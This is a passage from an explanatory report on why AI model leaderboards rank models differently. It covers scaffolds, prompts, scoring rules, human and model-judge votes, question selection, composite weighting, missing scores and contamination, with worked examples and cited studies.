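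Public leaderboards show larger differences. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) looked at models that appear on the SWE-bench leaderboard with more than one scaffold and found a median gap of 15.6 points between a model's best and worst scores, compared with 5.4 points when the same model and scaffold appeared more than once. But these entries come from different dates, and many use older models such as GPT-4o. One scaffold went from 198 solved tasks to 314 with the same model, probably because its makers had improved it in between. Liu and Han's results are better evidence of how much the choice among current, well-made scaffolds matters.

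Adding more tasks doesn't remove the influence of the scaffold. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimate how reliably a benchmark ranks the underlying models:

$$R = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{IM}^2}{n_i} + \dfrac{\sigma_{MA}^2}{n_a} + \dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_i n_a}}$$

In this formula, $n_i$ is the number of tasks and $n_a$ the number of scaffolds. The variance $\sigma_M^2$ comes from general differences between models, $\sigma_{IM}^2$ from models doing better on particular tasks, $\sigma_{MA}^2$ from models doing better with particular scaffolds, and $\sigma_e^2$ from everything else. Adding tasks shrinks only the terms that contain $n_i$. If $\sigma_{MA}^2$ equals $\sigma_M^2$, $R$ cannot exceed 0.5 with one scaffold or 0.75 with three, however many tasks there are.

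Across nine agent benchmarks, $R$ ranged from 0.15 to 0.84. It was lowest on Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing test, where unlimited tasks would have raised it only from 0.148 to 0.153. Rankings of fixed combinations of model and scaffold were much more reliable, at 0.94 to 0.99. A leaderboard can therefore be useful for choosing a product even when it is a poor guide to which model is better. The estimates for models are rough, though, because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds.

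*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a reason why overall rankings often change little when the scaffold changes: it is hard to build a scaffold that lifts a weak model above a much stronger one. Models with similar scores can still easily swap places.

### Fixing, averaging or tuning the settings

The simplest remedy is to run every model the same way. Artificial Analysis sets the number of attempts, tool access and scoring method for each of the nine evaluations in its index. Models can use tools in six of these evaluations. They get five attempts at each of the 40 physics problems in CritPt, but one at each of the 3,000 questions in AA-Omniscience, where chance matters less.

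Two leaderboards with the same protocol should agree more, but they may only share a bias. In the invented example, leaderboards would all put A first if they used prompt 1 and B first if they used prompt 2. Protocols also change over time. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page notes a major upgrade to its scaffold in February 2026, so comparing scores from before and after the upgrade could mislead.

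Another option is to average over many prompts. In the example, A would win with 71% to B's 70%. Averaging makes the result depend less on which prompt happens to be used. In simulations based on the Open LLM Leaderboard, *The Leaderboard Lottery* found that the reported winner was truly the best model at most 58% of the time when the prompts varied. But ten prompts cost about ten times as much to run as one, and someone still has to choose them.

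The average score across prompts suits someone who wants a model that copes with whatever users type, while a company that will write one prompt and use it for months may care more about the best score. Mizrahi and colleagues found that models built on LLaMA matched those built on T5 when each used its best prompt, but did worse on average because they handled many paraphrases of the prompt poorly.

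Letting each developer tune its own setup measures that best case, and in the example B would win with 76% to A's 72%. The result then depends partly on how much effort each developer puts in. Starace notes that the evaluator METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models in its time-horizon study and did less tuning for the others. Trying more prompts also gives a model more chances to score well by luck, unless the developer chooses the prompt using separate questions. Aali and colleagues kept the test questions out of the tuning, but their best-prompt rankings use each model's highest test score across the methods, so some of the gains they report may be due to luck.

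## Scoring rules: answer keys, human votes and model judges

Two leaderboards can give a model different scores on the same questions because they award credit by different rules. This became widely known in 2023 through a dispute over MMLU. Users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, run by the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored far lower there than in the paper that introduced them. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to three programs that marked the same questions in different ways.

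### Three ways to mark MMLU

The original program, from the Berkeley team that created MMLU, compares only the probabilities the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D coming next, and takes the most likely one as the answer. Stanford's HELM framework checks whether the text the model generates is the right letter. The leaderboard's harness, from the non-profit lab EleutherAI, compared the probabilities of whole answers, meaning the letter followed by the text of the option.

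Sometimes a model assigns a higher probability to an unrelated word than to any of the four letters. The Berkeley program ignores that word and gives credit if the right letter is more probable than the other three, while HELM marks the answer wrong. All three programs put five worked examples in the prompt, which makes such answers less likely. That may be why the Berkeley program and HELM gave nearly the same scores.

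Comparing whole answers brings in another choice. The log-probability of an answer is the sum over its $T$ tokens:

$$\log P(\text{answer}) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_t$$

Each extra token lowers an option's total log-probability, so long options are at a disadvantage. An option with two tokens at probability 0.5 each gets a probability of 0.25, while one with six tokens at 0.7 each gets 0.12. A harness can correct for length by dividing the total log-probability by the number of tokens, $T$, in which case the longer option here scores higher.

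These are the scores of five of the eight models that Hugging Face tested:

| Model | Letter probabilities (Berkeley) | Generated text (HELM) | Whole answers (EleutherAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA 13B | 47.0% | 47.1% | 37.7% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

Falcon 40B ranked third under the first two rules and first under EleutherAI's, where it led by 3.9 points. The lead wasn't luck, because MMLU has enough questions to keep the standard error of each score to only about 0.4 points. Across all eight models, tau between the Berkeley and EleutherAI rankings was 0.64. The prompts also differed slightly, so the scoring rules may not explain all of the disagreement.

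LLaMA 65B lost 15 points when the harness compared whole answers, but GPT-NeoX gained 7. GPT-NeoX scored about 25% under the other rules, which is what guessing would give. Perhaps it could sometimes recognise a plausible answer but hadn't learned to reply with a letter.

EleutherAI's harness soon adopted scoring similar to the original program's, and Hugging Face began rerunning the models. Hugging Face didn't conclude that any of the rules was best. Comparing only the four answer letters may help weak models too much, and it requires probabilities that companies don't always reveal for closed models.

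### Finding and checking the answer

When a harness marks generated text, it first has to find the answer. A simple search for "Answer:" followed by a letter will miss "I'd go with C". If a model switches answers while reasoning, a harness that takes the first letter will record a different answer from one that takes the last.

Grading open questions also requires recognizing equivalent answers, such as 0.5, 1/2 and "one half". Answers in the physics test CritPt can be numbers, symbolic expressions or Python functions, and Artificial Analysis sends them to the test's official grading server.

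Extraction errors, like prompt changes, reorder models only if they affect some models more than others. Suppose model A answers 80% of the questions correctly and model B answers 78%, but the harness fails to recognize 5% of A's correct answers and 1% of B's. A then scores 76.0% and B scores 77.2%.

### Partial credit

Long tasks often have many requirements, and a model can meet most of them without meeting all. Suppose model A meets nine of ten requirements on every task, while model B meets all ten on half the tasks and six on the rest. With partial credit, A leads by 90% to 80%. If only complete successes count, B leads by 50% to 0%.

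*ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports partial-credit scores and complete-success rates for seven models on 75 tasks from real research projects, with about 16 checklist items per task. The partial-credit scores spanned 13.1 points, while the complete-success rates spanned 40.4 points. GPT-6.1 Sol came first on both measures, with 92.7% of items and 66.2% of tasks.

Only one pair of models changed order. Qwen3.8-Max's task completion rate was 7.1 points higher than GLM-5.3-Flash's, but its partial-credit score was 1.2 points lower. Scores varied enough over three rounds of testing that neither gap is reliable, so the reversal could be due to chance.

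The choice of checklist items had a clearer effect. When Lin and colleagues counted only the items about the requested output and general professional standards, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and Kimi-K3 each completed about 69% of the tasks. When they added requirements from earlier in the project and from its existing files, without rerunning the models, the rates fell to 40.0%, 31.6% and 28.4%.

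### Wrong answers and abstentions

A test that gives zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know" rewards guessing. One remedy is to subtract a penalty $\lambda$ for each wrong answer:

$$\text{score} = \text{correct} - \lambda \times \text{wrong}$$

Suppose model A answers all 100 questions and gets 60 right, while model B answers 60, gets 50 right and abstains on the other 40. Without a penalty for wrong answers, A leads by 60 to 50. If each wrong answer subtracts a point, B leads by 40 to 20. The models tie when the penalty is a third of a point.

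With a penalty of $\lambda$ points for a wrong answer, guessing raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which is 50% for a penalty of one point.

On AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis scores accuracy and hallucination separately. Accuracy makes up 10% of its composite index, and a low hallucination rate makes up another 5%. A slightly less accurate model can therefore score higher if it makes fewer false claims.

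### One attempt or several

Pass@1 is the probability that a single attempt at a task succeeds, and pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts does. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose model A always solves half the tasks and never solves the others, while model B has a 40% chance of solving any task on each attempt. A leads on pass@1 by 50% to 40%, but B leads on pass@5 by 92% to 50%.

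Pass@5 is useful when software tests, or some other check, can pick out the attempt that worked. Pass@1 is more useful to someone who will get only one answer and can't easily check it.

In practice, evaluators don't know $p$. They run $n$ attempts, count the $c$ successes, and work out what share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts contains at least one success:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

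With two successes in five attempts, pass@1 is 0.4 and pass@2 is 1 − 3/10, or 0.7.

A leaderboard may run a test several times and still report pass@1 rather than pass@k. Artificial Analysis does this for CritPt and Terminal-Bench 4.0, so the repeated runs only make the average more stable.

### Turning votes into ratings

Human votes need a different kind of scoring rule, because there is no answer key. The Bradley-Terry model gives each model a rating $r$ and assumes that

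$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

A model rated 0.4 higher than its opponent should win about 60% of the time. Conversely, 60 wins in 100 votes imply a rating gap of ln(60/40), or about 0.41. Arena rescales these ratings into the four-digit scores on its leaderboard.

With many models, the software looks for the set of ratings that makes the observed votes most likely. Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, in effect counted each tie as half a win for both models, according to Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*.

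The method can compare models that were never compared directly. If A is rated 0.4 above B and B is rated 0.4 above C, A should beat C 69% of the time. But a single rating per model can't represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A. To show that one model is better at code and another at poetry, the leaderboard has to fit separate ratings for each task.

### What voters reward

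Voters reward other qualities besides correctness. Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance*, asked crowd workers, experts and language models to rate deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical errors.

Length and formatting matter enough to change the leaderboard. In 2024 the group behind Chatbot Arena wanted to know why GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes its answer, a method called style control, which adds a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

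$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j + \beta x_{ij})}}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ measures how much longer or more heavily formatted model $i$'s answer is than model $j$'s, and $\beta$ is the effect of that difference on voters. The software estimates $\beta$ and the ratings together from all the votes. If A beats B 60% of the time and its extra length accounts for 0.3 of the 0.41 gap, the remaining 0.11 means A would win about 53% of the time between answers of equal length. With this adjustment, GPT-4o mini fell in the ranking and Claude rose.

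In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues later added controls for tone and the number of emojis. Scale AI runs its own vote-based leaderboard, and its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes controls for length, formatting and how long an answer takes to load.

These adjustments can also remove real differences in quality. An answer may be longer because it explains more, and the regression can't fully separate the explanation from the length. Arena acknowledges a similar problem with tone, since positive answers may also tend to be better. The adjusted ranking therefore estimates how voters would choose if style were equal, and it depends on which features the leaderboard's makers count as style.

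In July 2026, Arena tried measuring errors directly. Search agents checked more than 2 million claims from models' answers, and 87% of those on the text board were true. In each pair of answers, the one whose claims have the higher average probability of being true wins a "factuality" vote. Users can view a ranking that combines these votes with the human ones, with factuality weighted at 25% by default. The factuality rule never penalizes a model for abstaining, but a model that makes mostly false claims loses even to one that makes no claims.

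As the weight on factuality increases, OpenAI and Grok models' scores rise or stay level, while Claude and Gemini models' scores fall or stay level. The scores of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fall sharply.

### Removing a few votes

Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change which model ranked first. They estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ratings. Removing two of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes (0.003%) moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second to first, above GPT-4-0125-preview.

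Both of those votes were losses to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets have a large effect in the Bradley-Terry model because each vote moves a rating in proportion to the difference between the result and the predicted probability. That difference is 0.5 for a loss to an equal opponent and 0.95 for a loss to an opponent rated 3 units lower.

This is a worst case, because Huang and colleagues searched for the two most damaging votes. Removing two at random would almost never matter. The result mainly shows that two versions of GPT-4 were nearly tied, which isn't very surprising, and that it would be a mistake to read anything into their order.

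Other vote-based rankings were less fragile:

| Ranking | Votes removed to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena, model judges | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Web-development arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is more robust because experts voted on carefully designed questions. But it compared only six models, and a wider gap between the top two would also make it more robust.

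Deliberate manipulation also takes few votes. In one study, a few hundred rigged votes out of 1.7 million significantly changed the top of the ranking.

### Biases of model judges

Language models can replace human voters at a fraction of the cost, but they have their own biases. A judge may pick an answer because it comes first, so careful evaluators show each pair in both orders and count a tie if the verdict changes. Norman and colleagues found that some judges were less consistent on harder questions. Three of 16 changed their verdicts at least 2.4 times as often on JudgeBench as on the easier MT-Bench, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more consistent on JudgeBench.

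Length and layout affect model judges too. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026), researchers from Microsoft and Yonsei University found that changing the length of answers reversed GPT-4o's choice 36.6% of the time. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer judges may do better.

Self-preference is probably the bias that worries leaderboard makers most, because it can favour a particular company. Arena reported in September 2026 that model judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than human voters do. *Preference Leakage* (Li et al., 2026) found that judges also favour "student" models trained on data from a model related to the judge, a bias that is harder to detect.

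Some of the evidence for self-preference is weaker than it looks. A judge that got a question wrong may be bad at spotting the right answer, and would then pick a wrong answer no matter who wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, compared judges with a baseline that accounts for this, and only 51% of the initial findings remained statistically significant.

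### Changing the judge

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five judges re-mark 4,000 Chatbot Arena battles between nine models from 2025. They compared each judge's ranking with the one from the original human votes:

| Judge | Tau with human ranking | Same verdict in both orders | Extra preference for its own company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 | 85.8% | +0.19 |
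| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 83.0% | −0.14 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 | 89.4% | +0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | 87.6% | +0.13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 | 78.5% | −0.04 |

The last column shows how much more each judge favoured its own company's models over other companies' models than human voters did. The scale counts a win as 1. Three judges favoured their own company, but Claude Haiku did the opposite. GPT-6 Luna showed no clear preference for OpenAI and strongly favoured Anthropic's models. Human voters put Claude Opus 4 seventh of the nine, while the Opus and Sonnet judges put it fourth.

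GPT-6 Luna reversed 15 of the 36 pairs of models. It ran with reasoning turned off, so the result may be a poor guide to how it would judge at a normal setting.

Collecting more verdicts from a biased judge doesn't remove its bias. On 23 pairs where voters had a fairly clear preference, Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably matched it on 22 pairs after only 25 verdicts each. Luna failed to match it reliably on 16 of the 23, even with the largest samples tested, up to 100 verdicts.

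Adding judges helps only sometimes. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that the choice of judge matters more than the prompt or the rating scale, and recommends combining two or three judges. In Han and Kim's study, however, a majority vote of all five judges gave a tau of 0.78, lower than the best two judges scored alone.

Other leaderboards barely change when a different judge is used. *FinTrace* (2026), a test of financial tasks, replaced a Claude judge with a DeepSeek one. The two rankings of 13 models had a tau of 0.95, with only two of the 78 pairs of models swapping order. Claude Opus 4.6 stayed first, so its lead didn't depend on a judge from its own family. On a subset of the *ARE-bench* tasks, DeepSeek and Qwen judges gave the same verdict on 93% of checklist items. Qwen was nearly always more lenient when they disagreed, but leniency towards every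 model mostly cancels out in a ranking. In rankings based on 20 of the tasks, changing the judge mainly reordered models with neighbouring ranks.

The type of question seems to matter. *FinTrace* and *ARE-bench* give the judge a detailed list of things to check, whereas Han and Kim asked which answer served the user better. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* also found judges less robust on more subjective tasks. The models being compared also matter. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) compared four judges on two tests of open-ended answers, and tau between the judges' rankings was 0.87 to 0.96 on AlpacaEval but 0.42 to 0.87 on Arena-Hard.

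### When votes and answer keys disagree

A model can do well with voters and badly on an answer key without either score being wrong. Arena found only a weak positive relationship between human preference and factuality. A model that refuses to give any information makes no false claims, but people rarely vote for it. A long, detailed answer may win the vote even if it contains several mistakes. Arena argues that rewarding style is legitimate because a chatbot has to communicate well.

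In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt compared rankings based on accuracy with rankings based on pairwise preferences and concluded that the preferences can reveal the accuracy ranking. Preferences should carry the most information about correctness when the judge can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

This defence covers a vote for a friendlier explanation, which expresses a real preference, but not a vote for the wrong drug dose. That voter has made a mistake and would presumably change the vote on learning the right dose. Scoring with an answer key also produces errors when it rejects a correct answer in an unexpected format.

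As judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 agreed with Arena's voters less than the much cheaper Haiku did. Han and Kim suggest that larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation, but they didn't test this. With only one vote per battle, the data can't show whether the voter or the model judge was right.

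## Which questions are counted and how scores are combined

Two leaderboards that mark answers the same way can still disagree because they count different questions. The choice of questions matters because models with similar totals get different ones wrong. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, compared models' answers on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU-Pro and GPQA. On MMLU-Pro, pairs of models with similar accuracy disagreed on 16% to 66% of the questions. Among models that scored above 60%, the range was 16% to 38%. The results on GPQA were similar.

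These figures include questions on which the two models gave different wrong answers, which don't affect the ranking. If two models each got 70% right and their mistakes were unrelated, exactly one of them would be right on 42% of the questions (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). The stronger models disagreed less than that, so they must often fail on the same questions.

Even a small amount of disagreement can decide a ranking, though. Suppose two models both score 70%, but 8% of all the questions are answered correctly only by the first model and another 8% only by the second. A leaderboard that left out the questions only the first gets right would put the second almost 9 points ahead. Only the questions that exactly one model gets right affect the gap, so paired comparison, covered two sections below, focuses on them.

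Often the difference follows topics. In this invented example, the two models tie on a test with equal numbers of mathematics and law questions:

| Model | Mathematics | Law | Half of each | 70% mathematics | 70% law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% | 70% | 74% | 66% |
| B | 60% | 80% | 70% | 66% | 74% |

If a share $w$ of the questions comes from topic 1, and A leads by $g_1$ points on topic 1 and $g_2$ on topic 2, A's overall lead is

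$$g = w\,g_1 + (1-w)\,g_2$$

Changing the mix of questions can reverse the order of two models only if each model leads on some part of the test. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 8 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the knowledge half of HLE-Diamond, and the two tied on the other half. Changing the balance between the halves could therefore make Claude Opus 5.5's lead anything from 0 to 8 points, but couldn't put GPT-6 Astra ahead.

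### What a single benchmark contains

Most benchmarks mix different kinds of items, even when they report a single score. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* introduces BenchHub, a collection of 839,000 items from 54 benchmarks that researchers can sort by features such as subject and skill. Benchmarks with similar aims had quite different contents, and reweighting or resampling the items changed some model rankings.

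In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) grouped questions by which models got them right. Keeping one question from each group, or changing the weights within groups, moved some models by up to five places in the ranking. Subject labels can miss what the questions in a group have in common. For example, ANLI tests whether one statement follows from another, but notes from its human annotators suggest that models got some items wrong because they couldn't do the arithmetic.

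Ailem and colleagues also tried 100,000 random sets of weights. The top two models on ANLI swapped places in about half of them, while the ranking on CNN/Daily Mail, a summarization test, almost never changed. Two tied models would produce the ANLI result, because random weights favour neither. Giving every question its own random weight is a form of resampling known as the Bayesian bootstrap, so the experiment mostly measures sampling error. Changing the topic mix moves the weights of many related questions together and can have a much larger effect.

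### Hard, sampled and revised subsets

Benchmark makers often select part of a test and label it "hard", "verified" or "diamond". Artificial Analysis uses only 40 of the 70 physics problems in CritPt v2, because seven leading models had solved the other 30 in all five attempts. GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on the 40 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61%. If both could solve all 30 easier problems, they would score about 84% and 78% on the full test. Dropping those problems would then widen the gap from about 6 points to 11 without changing the order. But a model outside the seven might fail some of the easier problems, and its score on the hard subset would not show that.

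Filtering questions is riskier when it relies on one model's mistakes. Suppose models A and B each get half of 100 questions right, and the testers keep only the questions that A missed. A's score drops to zero, while B may still get many right.

Even a subset of questions chosen for variety can be misleading. Ailem and colleagues built a subset of ANLI by repeatedly adding the question least like those already chosen, and every model scored about 50% on the first 400 questions. Random subsets gave scores much closer to those on the full test.

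Different sets of questions can share one name, as with Humanity's Last Exam. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, describes 3,000 questions. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* describes 2,700, and the later full version has 2,500. Scale AI says the makers removed questions whose answers were easy to find on the web and replaced some of them from a backup pool. A separate project, *HLE-Verified* (2026), labels questions as correct, revised or still uncertain.

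Before adopting HLE-Diamond, Artificial Analysis used only the 2,158 text questions from the full HLE so that it could fairly compare models with and without image input. HLE-Diamond includes 272 image questions, and a model that can't process images is still scored out of all 1,000 questions. A model that answers 60% of the text questions correctly and none of the image questions scores about 44%. Leaving out image questions hides a weakness that matters to some users, but including them makes the model look worse to someone who only needs text.

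The older scores can also be hard to compare with each other. According to Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*, other tables often mix results from the full test with results from the text-only version.

### Averages, standardized scores and win rates

A leaderboard with several benchmarks needs a rule for combining their scores. The simplest is a plain average, but this gives more influence to tests on which scores vary widely. A standardized average corrects for that by measuring how far model $m$'s score on test $t$ is from the test's mean, in standard deviations:

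$$z_{mt} = \frac{x_{mt} - \bar{x}_t}{s_t}$$

Another option is the mean win rate, which is the share of other models that a model beats, averaged over the $T$ tests. With $n$ models,

$$W_m = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\text{number of models } m \text{ beats on test } t}{n-1}$$

In this invented example, the rules disagree about which model is best:

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Average | Standardized average | Mean win rate |
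|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 55 | 68.3 | 0.59 | 67% |
| B | 70 | 65 | 61 | 65.3 | 0.65 | 83% |
| C | 60 | 50 | 46 | 52.0 | −1.23 | 0% |

A has the highest average because it won test 1 by 20 points. Standardizing the scores reduces the effect of that lead, and the win rate does not depend on the size of the lead, so B comes first under both.

Adding two models that are good at test 1 and bad at the rest puts A in first place by win rate, although A's and B's scores haven't changed. D scores 80, 45 and 40, and E scores 85, 42 and 38. A's win rate rises to 83% and B's falls to 75%. D and E both rank between A and B on test 1, so A beats both of them there, while B loses to both. With only D added, A and B would tie. A also moves ahead on the standardized average, by 0.96 to 0.76. The plain averages of A and B stay the same whatever other models are in the table.

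The way a benchmark combines its results also affects how far apart models appear. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on simple tasks grouped into families of four related prompts. The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right. All five score 100% if one success per family is enough, but their scores range from 80.5% to 92.4% if all four must succeed.

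Much of that wider spread comes from requiring all four attempts to be right. If attempts were independent, success rates of 96% and 98% would become 85% and 92%. The stricter rule also widens chance differences between models, so a wider gap isn't necessarily more reliable.

### Weighted indexes

A weighted index multiplies each test's score by its weight and adds up the results:

$$\text{index}_m = \sum_t w_t\, x_{mt}, \qquad \sum_t w_t = 1$$

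In the first table, A leads only if test 1 has a weight of more than about 22%, assuming the other two tests share the rest equally.

A test's influence on the combined score depends on its scale as well as its official weight. AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, has a weight of 15% in the Artificial Analysis index. Its results are ratings, like Arena's, and Artificial Analysis converts them by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. A rating gap of 100 therefore adds 0.75 points to the index. If Artificial Analysis divided by 1,000 instead, the same gap would add 1.5 points, though the weight would still be 15%.

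New tests can change an index a lot. When Artificial Analysis introduced version 5 in October, the gap between the leader and the best open-weights model (one whose weights people can download) grew from 3 points to 12. That model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, although its developer hadn't released the weights yet. The published scores show where its gap to the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, came from:

| Test | Weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Contribution to the gap |
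|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 points |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.8 points |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 points |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 46% | 28% at most | at least 2.7 points |

All four tests were new or revised in version 5. Together they account for at least 11 of the 12 points, which leaves about a point or less, given rounding, for the five tests in the other half of the index. On a leaderboard made from only those five, the two models would be nearly level. The new tests may be better at revealing a real difference, or Kimi's developer may have had less time to prepare for them.

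The Artificial Analysis index has changed so much that its scores can't be compared over time. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed nine tests. By October, it had replaced four of them with successors and dropped the other five. Claude Opus 5 led with 63 in August (Artificial Analysis, 2026), but the newer Claude Opus 5.5 led with only 58 in October. Between those dates, Artificial Analysis added two difficult tests and dropped GPQA Diamond because the top models' scores were too close to the ceiling.

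The rankings also changed. Claude Fable 5.1 was first in early September but outside the top three in October, while GPT-6 Astra was second both times. Smaller revisions can leave the order unchanged, as the August update mostly did.

### Missing scores

An average also depends on how a leaderboard handles missing results. In the first table of three models, suppose A's developer publishes all three scores and B's publishes only the best one. Averaging the published scores puts B first, by 70 to 68.3. Counting missing scores as zero would cut B's average to 23.3, which is just as misleading. Using only tests with published scores for both models is fairer, but here that leaves one test, which B's developer chose.

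Gaps in published scores are common. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) compares published results from leading, mid-sized and Indian models. Only 3 of the 30 benchmarks in its tables for seven areas have a score from all three groups. Developers of the leading models had stopped reporting scores on MMLU and MATH-500, where Indian models did particularly well. Claude Opus 5 had the best published score on the coding test SWE-bench Pro, but Anthropic hadn't published results for three of the other coding tests, so the model was missing from those comparisons.

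A missing score could mean that the developer never ran the test, or that it ran the test and withheld a result it didn't like. Agarwal and Jain point out that you usually can't tell which from the public record. If developers tend to leave out bad results, averages of published scores will be too high, and the most selective developers will benefit most.

Results can also be missing within a benchmark. Stanford AIMS Lab's response matrix for *Humanity's Last Exam* covers 19 models and 1,792 items, but only 39% of its cells have results. Two models' averages aren't comparable if one model was tested on easier items. A leaderboard can adjust for this by estimating how hard each test or item is, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does for whole benchmarks.

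### Choosing weights for a purpose

Instead of choosing weights by judgment, researchers can learn them from users' preferences. Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, give each question a weight and add up the weights of the questions a model gets right. For every pair in which users prefer model $i$ to model $j$, the training penalty is

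$$\log\left(1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}\right)$$

where $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the models' weighted scores. The penalty is large when the less preferred model scores higher, so training raises the weights of questions that the preferred models tend to get right. The formula doesn't require positive weights, which means that a correct answer can lower a model's score.

Gutierrez and colleagues used about 21,000 questions from five benchmarks. They learned how to weight the scores using data from smaller models, then ranked models with at least 70 billion parameters. With equal weights, 54% of model pairs were in the same order as in a target ranking for helpfulness. The learned weights increased this to 78%, which raises Kendall's tau from 0.08 to 0.56.

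However, the preferences came from reward models, which are trained to predict which answers people or other models will prefer. The learned weights matched a second reward model's helpfulness ranking on only 62% of pairs, no better than the single task that best matched that ranking. The method also needed around 1,000 models and 5,000 questions to work well, although twenty models could be enough, but only if the researchers already knew which ones to pick.

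No set of weights is neutral. Counting every question equally favours topics with many questions, and counting every benchmark equally favours topics with many benchmarks. Including more varied tests doesn't solve this, because the more the tests disagree, the more the ranking depends on the weights. Moving weight from one test to another changes model A's lead over model B in proportion to the difference between A's leads on the two tests. If those leads are similar, the weights hardly matter, but the extra test adds little information.

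Publishers of a composite score have good reason to state whose use it represents, because the order of the models can depend on how the tests are weighted. This matters less when one model beats another on every test, since any positive weights would then give the same order. But in the October index, six models each led at least one test. Artificial Analysis describes the index as reflecting real-world use, yet research-level physics makes up 10% of it, presumably far more than its share of actual use.

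Even when questions are weighted to match a user's tasks, an accuracy ranking can put the worse model for those tasks first, because some errors matter more than others. Yang and Wang simulated a drug study in which AI models read patients' records for side effects. The drug's true effect was 1. With a model that was 85.0% accurate and made random errors, the study estimated the effect at 0.62. With a model that was 93.6% accurate but tended to miss side effects in treated patients, the estimate was only 0.37.

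Leaderboards could also report how much their weights would have to change for a different model to lead. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by one point overall. It was four points ahead on FrontierCode 2.0 and four behind on Terminal-Bench-Science, so moving about 12.5 percentage points of weight from the coding test to the science test would produce a tie. That is most of FrontierCode's 15% weight, though a laboratory that rarely writes software might well choose such weights.

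## Uneven preparation for particular tests

Two leaderboards can also disagree because a developer prepared its model better for one of them. Sometimes a benchmark's questions and answers leak into a model's training data, a problem called contamination. Developers can also train a model on the kind of task a benchmark uses without using the benchmark's own questions. On leaderboards that allow it, a developer can submit many variants of a model and publish only the best result.

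Preparing a model for particular tests raises its position on some leaderboards more than on others. Leaked answers help only on the benchmark they came from. Practice at multiple-choice questions helps on every multiple-choice test, but less on tests in other formats. A model variant chosen because Arena's voters preferred it may be no better on other tests.

### Contamination and practice

A little contamination can be enough to change a ranking. Suppose a model would normally get a share $a$ of a benchmark's items right but has memorized the answers to a share $m$ of them. If the memorized items are typical, then

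$$\text{score} = a + m(1-a)$$

A model that would otherwise score 70% scores 73% after memorizing a tenth of a benchmark's answers, which puts it ahead of an uncontaminated model that scores 72%. On a benchmark with no leaked answers, it would be two points behind.

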